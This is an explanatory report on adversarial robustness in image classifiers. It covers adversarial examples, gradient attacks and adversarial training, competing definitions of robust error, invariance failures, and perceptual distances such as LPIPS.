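# Robustness as consistent outputs for perceptually similar inputs: adversarial examples and local smoothness

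## Classifiers, small perturbations and the first adversarial examples

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Under a common definition for neural networks, a network is robust if it gives consistent outputs for inputs that look alike to a person. Much of the interest in this definition comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model's answer becomes wrong, though a person would judge the input unchanged. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, a network trained in the ordinary way correctly labels 94.78% of test photographs, but none after an attacker changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

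Researchers have suspected from the start that such networks lack smoothness, meaning their outputs change too steeply or abruptly near ordinary images. Nearly all the theory and measurement on this question concerns image classifiers.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns one number for each possible class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. In a university lecture, Krishna (2025) presents the simplest classifier for such images, which multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class to get ten results. A neural network chains many such steps, with a simple nonlinear operation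 between them. The final numbers are called scores, or logits, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest score.

The margin is the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. In one of Krishna's worked examples, three classes have scores of −96.8, 437.9 and 61.95, so the classifier predicts the second class with a margin of about 376. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted class changes from one to the other. An image's distance from this boundary, measured in pixel space, depends on both the margin and how fast the scores change as the pixels change, so an image with a large margin can still be close to the boundary.

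Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. The usual loss converts the network's scores into probabilities and is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Attackers instead change the input to increase the loss.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. Most papers measure its size by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ length. The ℓ2 length is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it under the chosen measure.

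Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using ℓ∞. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not respond to a perturbation that changes every value by less than that. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is larger, at 8/255.

If all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 could also change only three values, moving each from 0 to 1. The first change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, while the second appears as a few obvious specks. Choosing a distance therefore means deciding which changes count as small.

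### The 2013 finding

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They began with a mostly unstated assumption that, for a training image x and a small enough radius ε, the network should give the correct class of x a high probability at x + r for every perturbation r shorter than ε. An imperceptible change does not normally turn one object into another, so the correct class normally stays the same, but a trained network may not classify the changed image correctly. They tested this by searching for the closest image to x that the network misclassified.

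Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r, measured by ℓ2 length, such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, adjusting the weight until the minimising r produced l. The result is an approximation, so a smaller perturbation may also produce l.

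The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried. They altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, had labelled correctly, and the network labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average change per pixel value across 64 examples was about 0.0065, and the altered pictures are hard to tell from the originals.

The most informative experiment used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three small networks. Networks A and B differed in size and learned from the same half. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The researchers then altered the test images either adversarially or with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel. The standard deviation (s.d.) in the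 table is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, s.d. 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A, s.d. 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, s.d. 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for A, amplified to s.d. 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Noise of 0.06 lowers network A's accuracy by a fifth of a percentage point, while an adversarial change of almost the same size lowers it to zero. The difference must therefore come from the direction of the change rather than its size. In the bottom row, perturbations computed for A and then amplified fool C on 43% of images, although C never saw A's training data. This is evidence against the idea that the errors come only from quirks of each network's own training run. These were small networks on an easy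 task, and the paper has no matching comparison with noise for AlexNet.

A further test pushed the noise much higher, to a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read the resulting digits, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. (Some later notes on the paper put this noise level at 0.1, which cannot be correct: at 0.1, no network in its tables had an error above 19%.)

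Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network that generalises well to new images could also fail on inputs very close to each of them. They guessed that adversarial inputs have "extremely low probability", so that a test set practically never contains one, and yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said that they did not know how often adversarial inputs occur. Goodfellow and colleagues soon found evidence against the second part of the guess. When they changed an image of a digit step by step along a single adversarial direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, whereas the comparison with the rationals would suggest isolated points.

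The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he summarized the finding under a heading that said the learned classifier "Isn't Perceptually Continuous". A function is continuous if one can keep the change in its output as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. The scores of these networks are continuous in that sense, as the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed on how much each layer can magnify a change imply. But they are not perceptually continuous, because changes too small for a person to notice are large enough to carry the scores across a decision boundary.

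### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

The 2013 search was for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Most later attacks fix a radius ε and search for the change within it that raises the loss most. They use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient once per image and moved every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, this single step gave one of their networks an error rate of 89.4%.

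Projected gradient descent repeats the step on a smaller scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel value a little way in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has left the ball, the attack puts it back at the nearest permitted value; then it computes a new gradient and goes on. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the putting back, the next image is

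Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) ),

where x is the current image and L is the loss. The loss has many separate peaks inside a ball, so nothing guarantees that the climb ends at the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found peaks of nearly equal height. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches will not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that such searches miss.

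In adversarial training, each step runs the attack on the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, keeping the original labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as finding the weights that minimise the average, over images, of the maximum loss in the ball around each image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut their network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on one-step examples. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger radii, networks with one-step training had no resistance to the repeated attack. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step attacks at 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

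That network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly throughout the perturbation ball. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, which lowered almost all the figures that the developers of defences had first published, according to the leaderboard's founding paper, *RobustBench*. AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% after a further attack that took account of that entry's design.

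A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer at a given input cannot change within a stated radius. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, this share can never exceed the accuracy under attack. For one small network on RobustBench, the two figures are close, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% under attack, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

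The best entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category in *VanillaBench*, none newer than 2024. They average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% on unaltered images. Researchers still use the test; for example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

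### The definition and what it leaves open

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) wrote a formula for the common definition of a robust network, one that gives consistent outputs for perceptually similar inputs. If f(x) is the network's output for an image x, and x′ is a perturbed copy of x, then D(f(x), f(x′)) should be small whenever d(x, x′) is small. Here d is a distance between images and D is a distance between outputs, but the formula doesn't specify which distances to use. This report examines that definition, which leaves three questions open.

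Consistent outputs can mean the same predicted label or similar predicted probabilities. Zheng and colleagues show two neighbouring video frames that a person cannot tell apart, but a network gave "fox" a probability of 27% for one and 63% for the other. With a threshold of 50%, the label changes between the frames. If the probabilities had been 63% and 99%, the label would have stayed the same, although the probability would have changed by the same amount. Consistent outputs can also be wrong, since a network can give the same incorrect label throughout a ball around an input. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) lists correct outputs and consistent outputs as separate requirements.

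Mądry and colleagues chose their ball of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and said that more comprehensive notions of similarity were an important direction for research. A fixed radius can match human judgement on one set of images but not on another. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a classifier that changes its answer on MNIST only when the digit has become hard for a person to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a person would generally keep the original label at every radius tested, but the classifier may change its answer.

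A definition of robustness must also specify which perturbations it covers. In the 2013 experiment, network A classified about 98% of digits correctly under random noise, but none under adversarial changes of almost exactly the same size. Whether it counts as robust therefore depends on whether the definition requires consistent outputs for typical perturbations or for all of them.

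## What counts as a consistent output

Zheng and colleagues' formula compares a network's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original. Other researchers compare the output on the perturbed image with a correct label, and a classifier can pass one of these tests while failing another. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on what robustness to attack means, and proposed a general scheme that covers many of the definitions in use. In their scheme, an adversarial example must be an input the attacker is allowed to use, be close enough to the original, and make the model misbehave. The tests of consistency differ in what they count as misbehaving.

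### What to compare the answer with

Let h(x) be the class a model predicts for an input x, and let c(x) be the true label, which for images is usually the label people would give. Let x′ be any input in the perturbation ball of radius ε around x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the published definitions by what they compare h(x′) with.

| Definition | The model fails at x if, for some x′ in the ball, | What a tester needs to know |
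|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Only the model |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The model and the true label of x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The model and the true label of every input in the ball |

Under each definition, a model's adversarial risk is the probability that it fails at an input drawn at random from the data. For corrupted instance, the risk is

Pr [ h(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ within ε of x ].

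Robust accuracy, which leaderboards such as RobustBench report, is one minus this risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses the more descriptive names "constant-in-the-ball" for corrupted instance and "exact-in-the-ball" for error region.

The definitions can disagree even about a perfect classifier. Suppose that inputs are points on a line, and that the true label is 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0. At x = 0.1 with radius 0.2, the ball runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so it contains −0.05, where a perfect classifier outputs 0. Both the classifier's output and the true label at x = 0.1 are 1, so the classifier fails under prediction change and under corrupted instance. It passes under error region because it is correct at every point in the ball.

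A constant classifier that outputs 1 everywhere passes under prediction change at every input and radius. At x = 0.1 with radius 0.2, it also passes under corrupted instance, since the true label of 0.1 is 1. But it fails under error region there, because it outputs 1 at −0.05, where the true label is not 1.

A third classifier has its threshold in the wrong place, at 0.1. At x = 0.05 with radius 0.01, it outputs 0 throughout the ball, so it passes under the prediction-change definition. The true label there is 1, so the classifier fails under the other two definitions.

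Since x belongs to the ball, a model passes the corrupted-instance definition exactly when it labels x correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball, which is the prediction-change requirement plus correctness at x. The error-region definition is neither stricter nor looser than the other two, because a perfect classifier can pass it and fail them, while a constant classifier can fail it and pass them.

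Diochnos and colleagues gave two assumptions under which all three definitions agree. If the model labels the original input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance become the same test. If no perturbation in the ball changes the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region become the same test. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) wrote in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. This is reasonable when the model labels a photograph correctly and nobody can see the change. Experiments are needed to determine whether it holds for the balls that researchers actually use.

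Authors often switch between definitions without comment. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes robustness as consistent predictions, but its formula requires the model to predict the true label throughout the ball. It then defines the maximal safe radius, the distance from x to the decision boundary, using only the model's prediction. The classifier with the misplaced threshold therefore has a maximal safe radius of 0.05 at x = 0.05, even though it misclassifies that point.

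The choice can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Gourdeau considers inputs that are strings of random bits, with an attacker who may flip one bit. Suppose the true label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1. Under corrupted instance, the true rule fails on half of all strings. These are the one eighth where all three bits are 1, since flipping any of them changes the answer, and the three eighths where exactly one of the three is 0, since flipping that bit changes the answer. A classifier that always answers 0 fails on only one eighth of strings, so it ranks above the true rule. Under error region, the true rule never fails, so the ranking reverses. Gourdeau proves that, for every true rule of this type, some constant classifier ranks above it under corrupted instance.

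Diochnos and colleagues studied the same type of rule and found a distortion in the other direction. Suppose a learned rule requires 100 particular bits to be 1, while the true rule requires only three of them. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule looks very robust under prediction change. But the attacker needs at most four flips on average to reach an input that the learned rule misclassifies, because setting the three relevant bits to 1 makes the true label 1 while the learned rule almost always still outputs 0. A classic learning algorithm produces overlong rules like this for many targets.

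For such reasons Diochnos and colleagues recommend error region as the default definition. However, a tester who uses it needs the true labels of inputs that nobody has labelled, and training data may not determine them. In a simple example from Gourdeau, the first two bits of every string in the data are equal, and the true label is either always the first bit or always the second. The two rules agree on all the data, so no amount of data is enough to tell which is correct, but an attacker can make them disagree by flipping either bit. Averaged over the two possible truths, any classifier has an error-region risk of at least one half, even if it makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

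### Ordinary error and boundary error

Most experiments use corrupted instance, and its risk splits into two parts that researchers can measure separately. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, defined natural error as the probability that a model mislabels an unaltered input. They defined boundary error as the probability that the model labels the input correctly but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. Then

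robust error = natural error + boundary error.

An input counts towards robust error if the model gives some point in the ball around it an answer other than the input's true label. Either the model mislabels the input itself, or it labels the input correctly but its answer changes somewhere in the ball. These cases cannot overlap, so robust error is the sum of their probabilities.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of the robust error in both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one comes from photographs that they label correctly before perturbation. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%, so every photograph it labels correctly lies within reach of the boundary. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, which could be higher because an attack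 can miss some failures.

Boundary error is not always a fault in the model, however, because it counts inputs near any of the model's decision boundaries, including those where the true label changes too. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. The best possible classifier follows the strips and has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. The constant classifier therefore has the lower robust error, 50% against 100%, even though the classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes when measured by error region.

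Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. It minimises a loss on the original images plus a penalty for the largest disagreement, within each ball, between the model's outputs on the original and on a perturbed copy. The penalty doesn't use the true label, so it discourages changes in prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The loss on the original images trains the model to classify them correctly, and a weight sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with strips, training leads to the constant classifier when nearly all the weight is on the penalty, and to the classifier that follows the strips when nearly all of it is on the loss.

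### Robustness at given inputs and robustness everywhere

A model is locally robust at x if it gives the same answer at every point within ε of x. It is globally robust if this holds at every possible input. Test-set figures measure local robustness, since they count the test inputs at which it holds.

When inputs are real numbers, a classifier that gives at least two different answers cannot be globally robust in this sense at any radius. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a short proof. On the straight line between an input that the classifier assigns to class a and one that it assigns to class b, there is a point where the answer changes. A ball of any radius around that point contains inputs with different answers.

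One example uses five training points on a line, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. A standard program fitted a classifier that labels all five correctly and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. At the training point 0.7, the classifier is locally robust for any radius below about 0.0054. At the switching point itself, it is not locally robust for any radius.

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof rules out a guarantee of robustness at every input. It does not show that efforts to certify robustness are futile, as they conclude, because a certificate concerns one given input and stays true there. In the example, the classifier gives a single answer everywhere within 0.005 of 0.7. They also criticise a yearly competition for verification tools because it tests networks only at sampled inputs, and the proof does show that certificates for a test set give no guarantee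 about other inputs. The usual way around this is to claim robustness only for likely inputs, but they rightly warn that such a claim is only as good as the estimate of which inputs are likely.

The impossibility also depends on using prediction change as the standard, which requires a classifier to keep its answer constant around every point. No useful classifier can do that. Under the error region standard, however, the perfect classifier in the earlier example, where the true label changes at 0, passes at every input and every radius.

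*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes a version of global robustness achievable by letting the model abstain. Under its definition, two inputs within ε of each other may never receive different classes, but either may receive an abstention. The model therefore abstains in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. For the classifier fitted to the five points, with ε at 0.1, a strip centred on the threshold would run from about 0.645 to 0.745, so the model would abstain on one of its own training points, 0.7. With the threshold halfway between the classes, at 0.55, all five points would lie outside the strip. A model that always abstains also meets the definition, so Leino and colleagues measure success by the share of inputs the model classifies correctly, counting abstentions as failures.

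Other researchers have weakened the requirement differently. *Reluplex*-style definitions allow small changes in the outputs, but Izza and Marques-Silva object that these can still change the class. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the requirement only to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, and describes a search for the lowest confidence at which the requirement holds. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the probability of a local failure instead of requiring local robustness everywhere. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the field has no agreed definition of global robustness.

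### Images that change class while the answer stays the same

Measuring prediction change cannot detect invariance failures, in which the true label changes but the model's output does not. A constant classifier is the extreme case, but accurate networks also fail this way. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) called these cases invariance-based adversarial examples.

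To find images that look different but get the same scores, the researchers built a classifier that can run in reverse, from its final numbers back to an image. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image does. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the prediction depends only on those. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. The classifier was not unusually poor, since its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of standard networks such as ResNet18, at 30.4%. A gradient-based search on the standard network ResNet152 produced similar results, with nearly identical scores.

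These changes had no size limit, so they do not conflict with a definition that concerns only small balls. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that some invariance failures are trivial without a limit. If a network misreads a 3 as an 8, that 3 is an invariance failure for every 8 the network reads correctly. The ImageNet result is stronger because Jacobsen and colleagues could combine the appearance of almost any photograph with the scores of another.

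One model can also have both faults, on different inputs. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The true label depends on the distance from the centre, but their classifier computed this distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can change the answer to "inner" by moving a point along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the missing coordinates, and the answer stays "inner". Testing for changed answers detects only the first kind of failure.

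Tramèr and colleagues then looked for invariance failures inside the balls for which researchers had made networks robust. They used MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks had reached high robustness at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other classes to find a close match. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match by no more than the permitted ℓ∞ radius. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

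Forty people each labelled 100 digit images, half of which were unmodified. An image counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 0% |
| Altered by program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by program | 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

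In a separate attack that limited the number of changed pixels rather than the size of each change, people relabelled 55% of the images. The median successful change affected 25 of the 784 pixels.

The researchers tested a network that was proven to keep the original label for 87% of test digits under any change within radius 0.4. Consistent with the proof, the network gave the original label on 96% of the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius. But its answers matched people's labels on only 63% of them. On the images altered by hand, its answers matched on 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, and the network's consistency caused the errors because it kept its answer on images that had become different digits.

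This network is robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions but not under the error-region definition, like the constant classifier on the line. Tramèr and colleagues argued more generally that keeping the same output too far from an input guarantees an error. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. Suppose a model labels x correctly and gives the same label throughout a ball around x with radius larger than ε*(x). The ball contains an image of another class, so the model labels that image wrongly.

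Their comparison of networks fits the argument. On the images that people relabelled at radius 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. At radius 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. These samples are small, since people relabelled only about a fifth of the program's images at 0.3, but all the robust networks in the comparison did worse than the ordinary one on both sets. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found more invariance failures at larger training radii.

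A network can be this insensitive and still score well on test digits because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the data contain features that predict the label and are very hard to disturb but do not define the class. On MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps predict whether a digit is an 8, even under changes of 0.4. In their artificial example, one feature is either −½ or ½, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is either −1 or 1 and agrees with the label for almost all the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same output under any change smaller than 1, so its robust accuracy at radius 0.99 is almost perfect. But an attacker can reverse the first feature, and with it the true label, with a change of just over ½. Under such attacks, the classifier's outputs never match the true labels. This failure does not show up on standard test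 data, because the two features almost never disagree there.

### Whether the radius or the distance is at fault

A defender of the common definition can reply that it applies only to inputs that look alike, and two images do not look alike if people see different digits in them. On this view, the radius is too large or ℓ∞ distance is a poor measure of similarity, but consistency is still a sound goal.

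The objection to the radius holds for the most striking figures. At 0.4, an attacker can change black pixels from 0 to 0.4 and white ones from 1 to 0.6, which removes four fifths of the contrast. Few people would call the result perceptually similar to the original. But Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, and people relabelled about a quarter of the altered images at that radius too.

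On photographs the usual radius is much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Some defences aim for robustness to 32/255, which may already be too much consistency. In another case, a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. None of these changes was as small as 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the reply holds for that benchmark as far as anyone has shown.

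A smaller radius does not remove every problem, though. Even networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on MNIST at radii below 0.1 had more invariance failures than an ordinary network. The altered images lay 0.3 or 0.4 from the originals, far outside the training radii, so these failures do not contradict the definition at the smaller radius. They show that training for consistency near the data can also make a network less sensitive to real differences farther away. The protection against ordinary attacks did not extend as far. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against an ordinary attack at 0.3, yet at that distance it was more prone to invariance failures than an undefended network.

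In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict on MNIST at radius 0.3 and tried to reduce it. They tested networks on 100 of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. Adversarial training raised accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9%, but the share of altered digits on which the network's answer matched people's labels fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then had ten people label 500 images altered by program, and trained a network on both these and ordinary adversarial examples. Adding the correctly labeled images eased the conflict but did not end it, as the network reached 79% under ordinary attack and 71% on the digits altered by hand.

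People had to label the training data. When Rauter and colleagues trained an initially undefended network on the program's own labels, which it took from the starting images, the network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They found that the program does not label the data correctly, which makes it hard to generate such training data automatically.

The objection to the distance is also right, and no choice of radius resolves it for every photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. A model that is robust within a radius below 19 may still change its answer because of this noise, but a radius of 19 or more requires the model to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

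Tramèr and colleagues therefore asked what a correct distance would require. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance, one can keep a single labelled example of each class and correctly classify every new input by assigning it to the class of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

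This result weakens the common definition less than it may seem to, because alignment is a much stronger condition than perceptual similarity. An aligned distance must place two 3s in very different handwriting closer together than a 3 and an 8 that differ by one short stroke, even though the 3 and the 8 may look more alike to people. The common definition needs only a distance and a radius for which the ball around a typical image contains no change of class, and a radius of 8/255 appears small enough for most CIFAR-10 photographs. A model that passes a test at that radius may still fail on larger changes that people would also ignore, such as the imperceptible noise on the goldfinch photograph.

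## What counts as a perceptually similar input

The common definition does not specify how to decide whether two images look alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) gives an ideal definition. Let d*(x, x′) be how different images x and x′ appear to people, and let ε* be the threshold below which nobody can tell them apart, which may vary from image to image. A robust classifier gives the same output for x and every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Measuring d* requires human judgments, which an attack cannot collect at every step, so researchers substitute a distance that a computer can calculate.

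### How norm balls fail

Researchers usually approximate the set of perceptually similar inputs with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball around the original, mainly because projected gradient descent is easy to run inside one. They assume that if the radius is small enough, every input in the ball looks like the original.

A ball can leave out images that look the same as the original, and it can include images that look different. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives examples of both. A slight shift or rotation is almost invisible but large in norm. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a vertical edge between a black half and a white half, and the picture moves sideways by one pixel. Along the edge, 32 pixels change from black to white, and each has three colour values. The ℓ∞ length of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its ℓ2 length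 is √96, or about 9.8, while changes within the usual ℓ∞ limit have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Conversely, an attacker can remove a few edges that matter for recognising an object with a change that is small in norm, because a norm treats all pixels alike. No radius fixes both problems, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a photograph of a goldfinch.

### LPIPS, a distance computed by a network

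Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a perceptual metric that Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. To compute it, one runs both images through a trained image classifier, usually AlexNet, and records the outputs of its internal layers, called activations. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers at every position. One divides each list by its own ℓ2 length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). This keeps the pattern of the activations and discards their overall strength. One then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of grid positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The LPIPS distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

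d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original version also applies weights learned from human judgements, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out.

One study compared LPIPS distance with human judgments. Online workers saw a photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the images were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, with about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This is strong agreement, but it compares averages over groups of images, so it is only weak evidence of how well LPIPS ranks two individual images.

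To attack a classifier under this metric, the researchers searched for an image x̃ that maximises

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

Here L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The second term is zero inside the LPIPS ball and grows with distance outside it. The attack adjusts the weight λ to find a misclassified image within the ball. They also used a faster version of this attack for adversarial training. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 of networks trained in different ways. "Warping" moves parts of the image slightly and "recolouring" alters its colours. The LPIPS-trained network's training included none of the first four attacks.

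| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Against the worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Against LPIPS | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

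The "all four" column counts images that a network labels correctly under each of the four attacks. LPIPS training did best on this measure, although it lost accuracy on unaltered images and under the ℓ∞ attack. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with five attacks, LPIPS training scored 32.5% on the equivalent measure, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that pixel norms differ widely between kinds of attack, so a norm ball would have to be huge to cover them all, while LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that are similarly visible.

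In the last column, even the network trained for consistency within LPIPS balls labelled only 9.8% of images correctly when the attacker searched those balls thoroughly.

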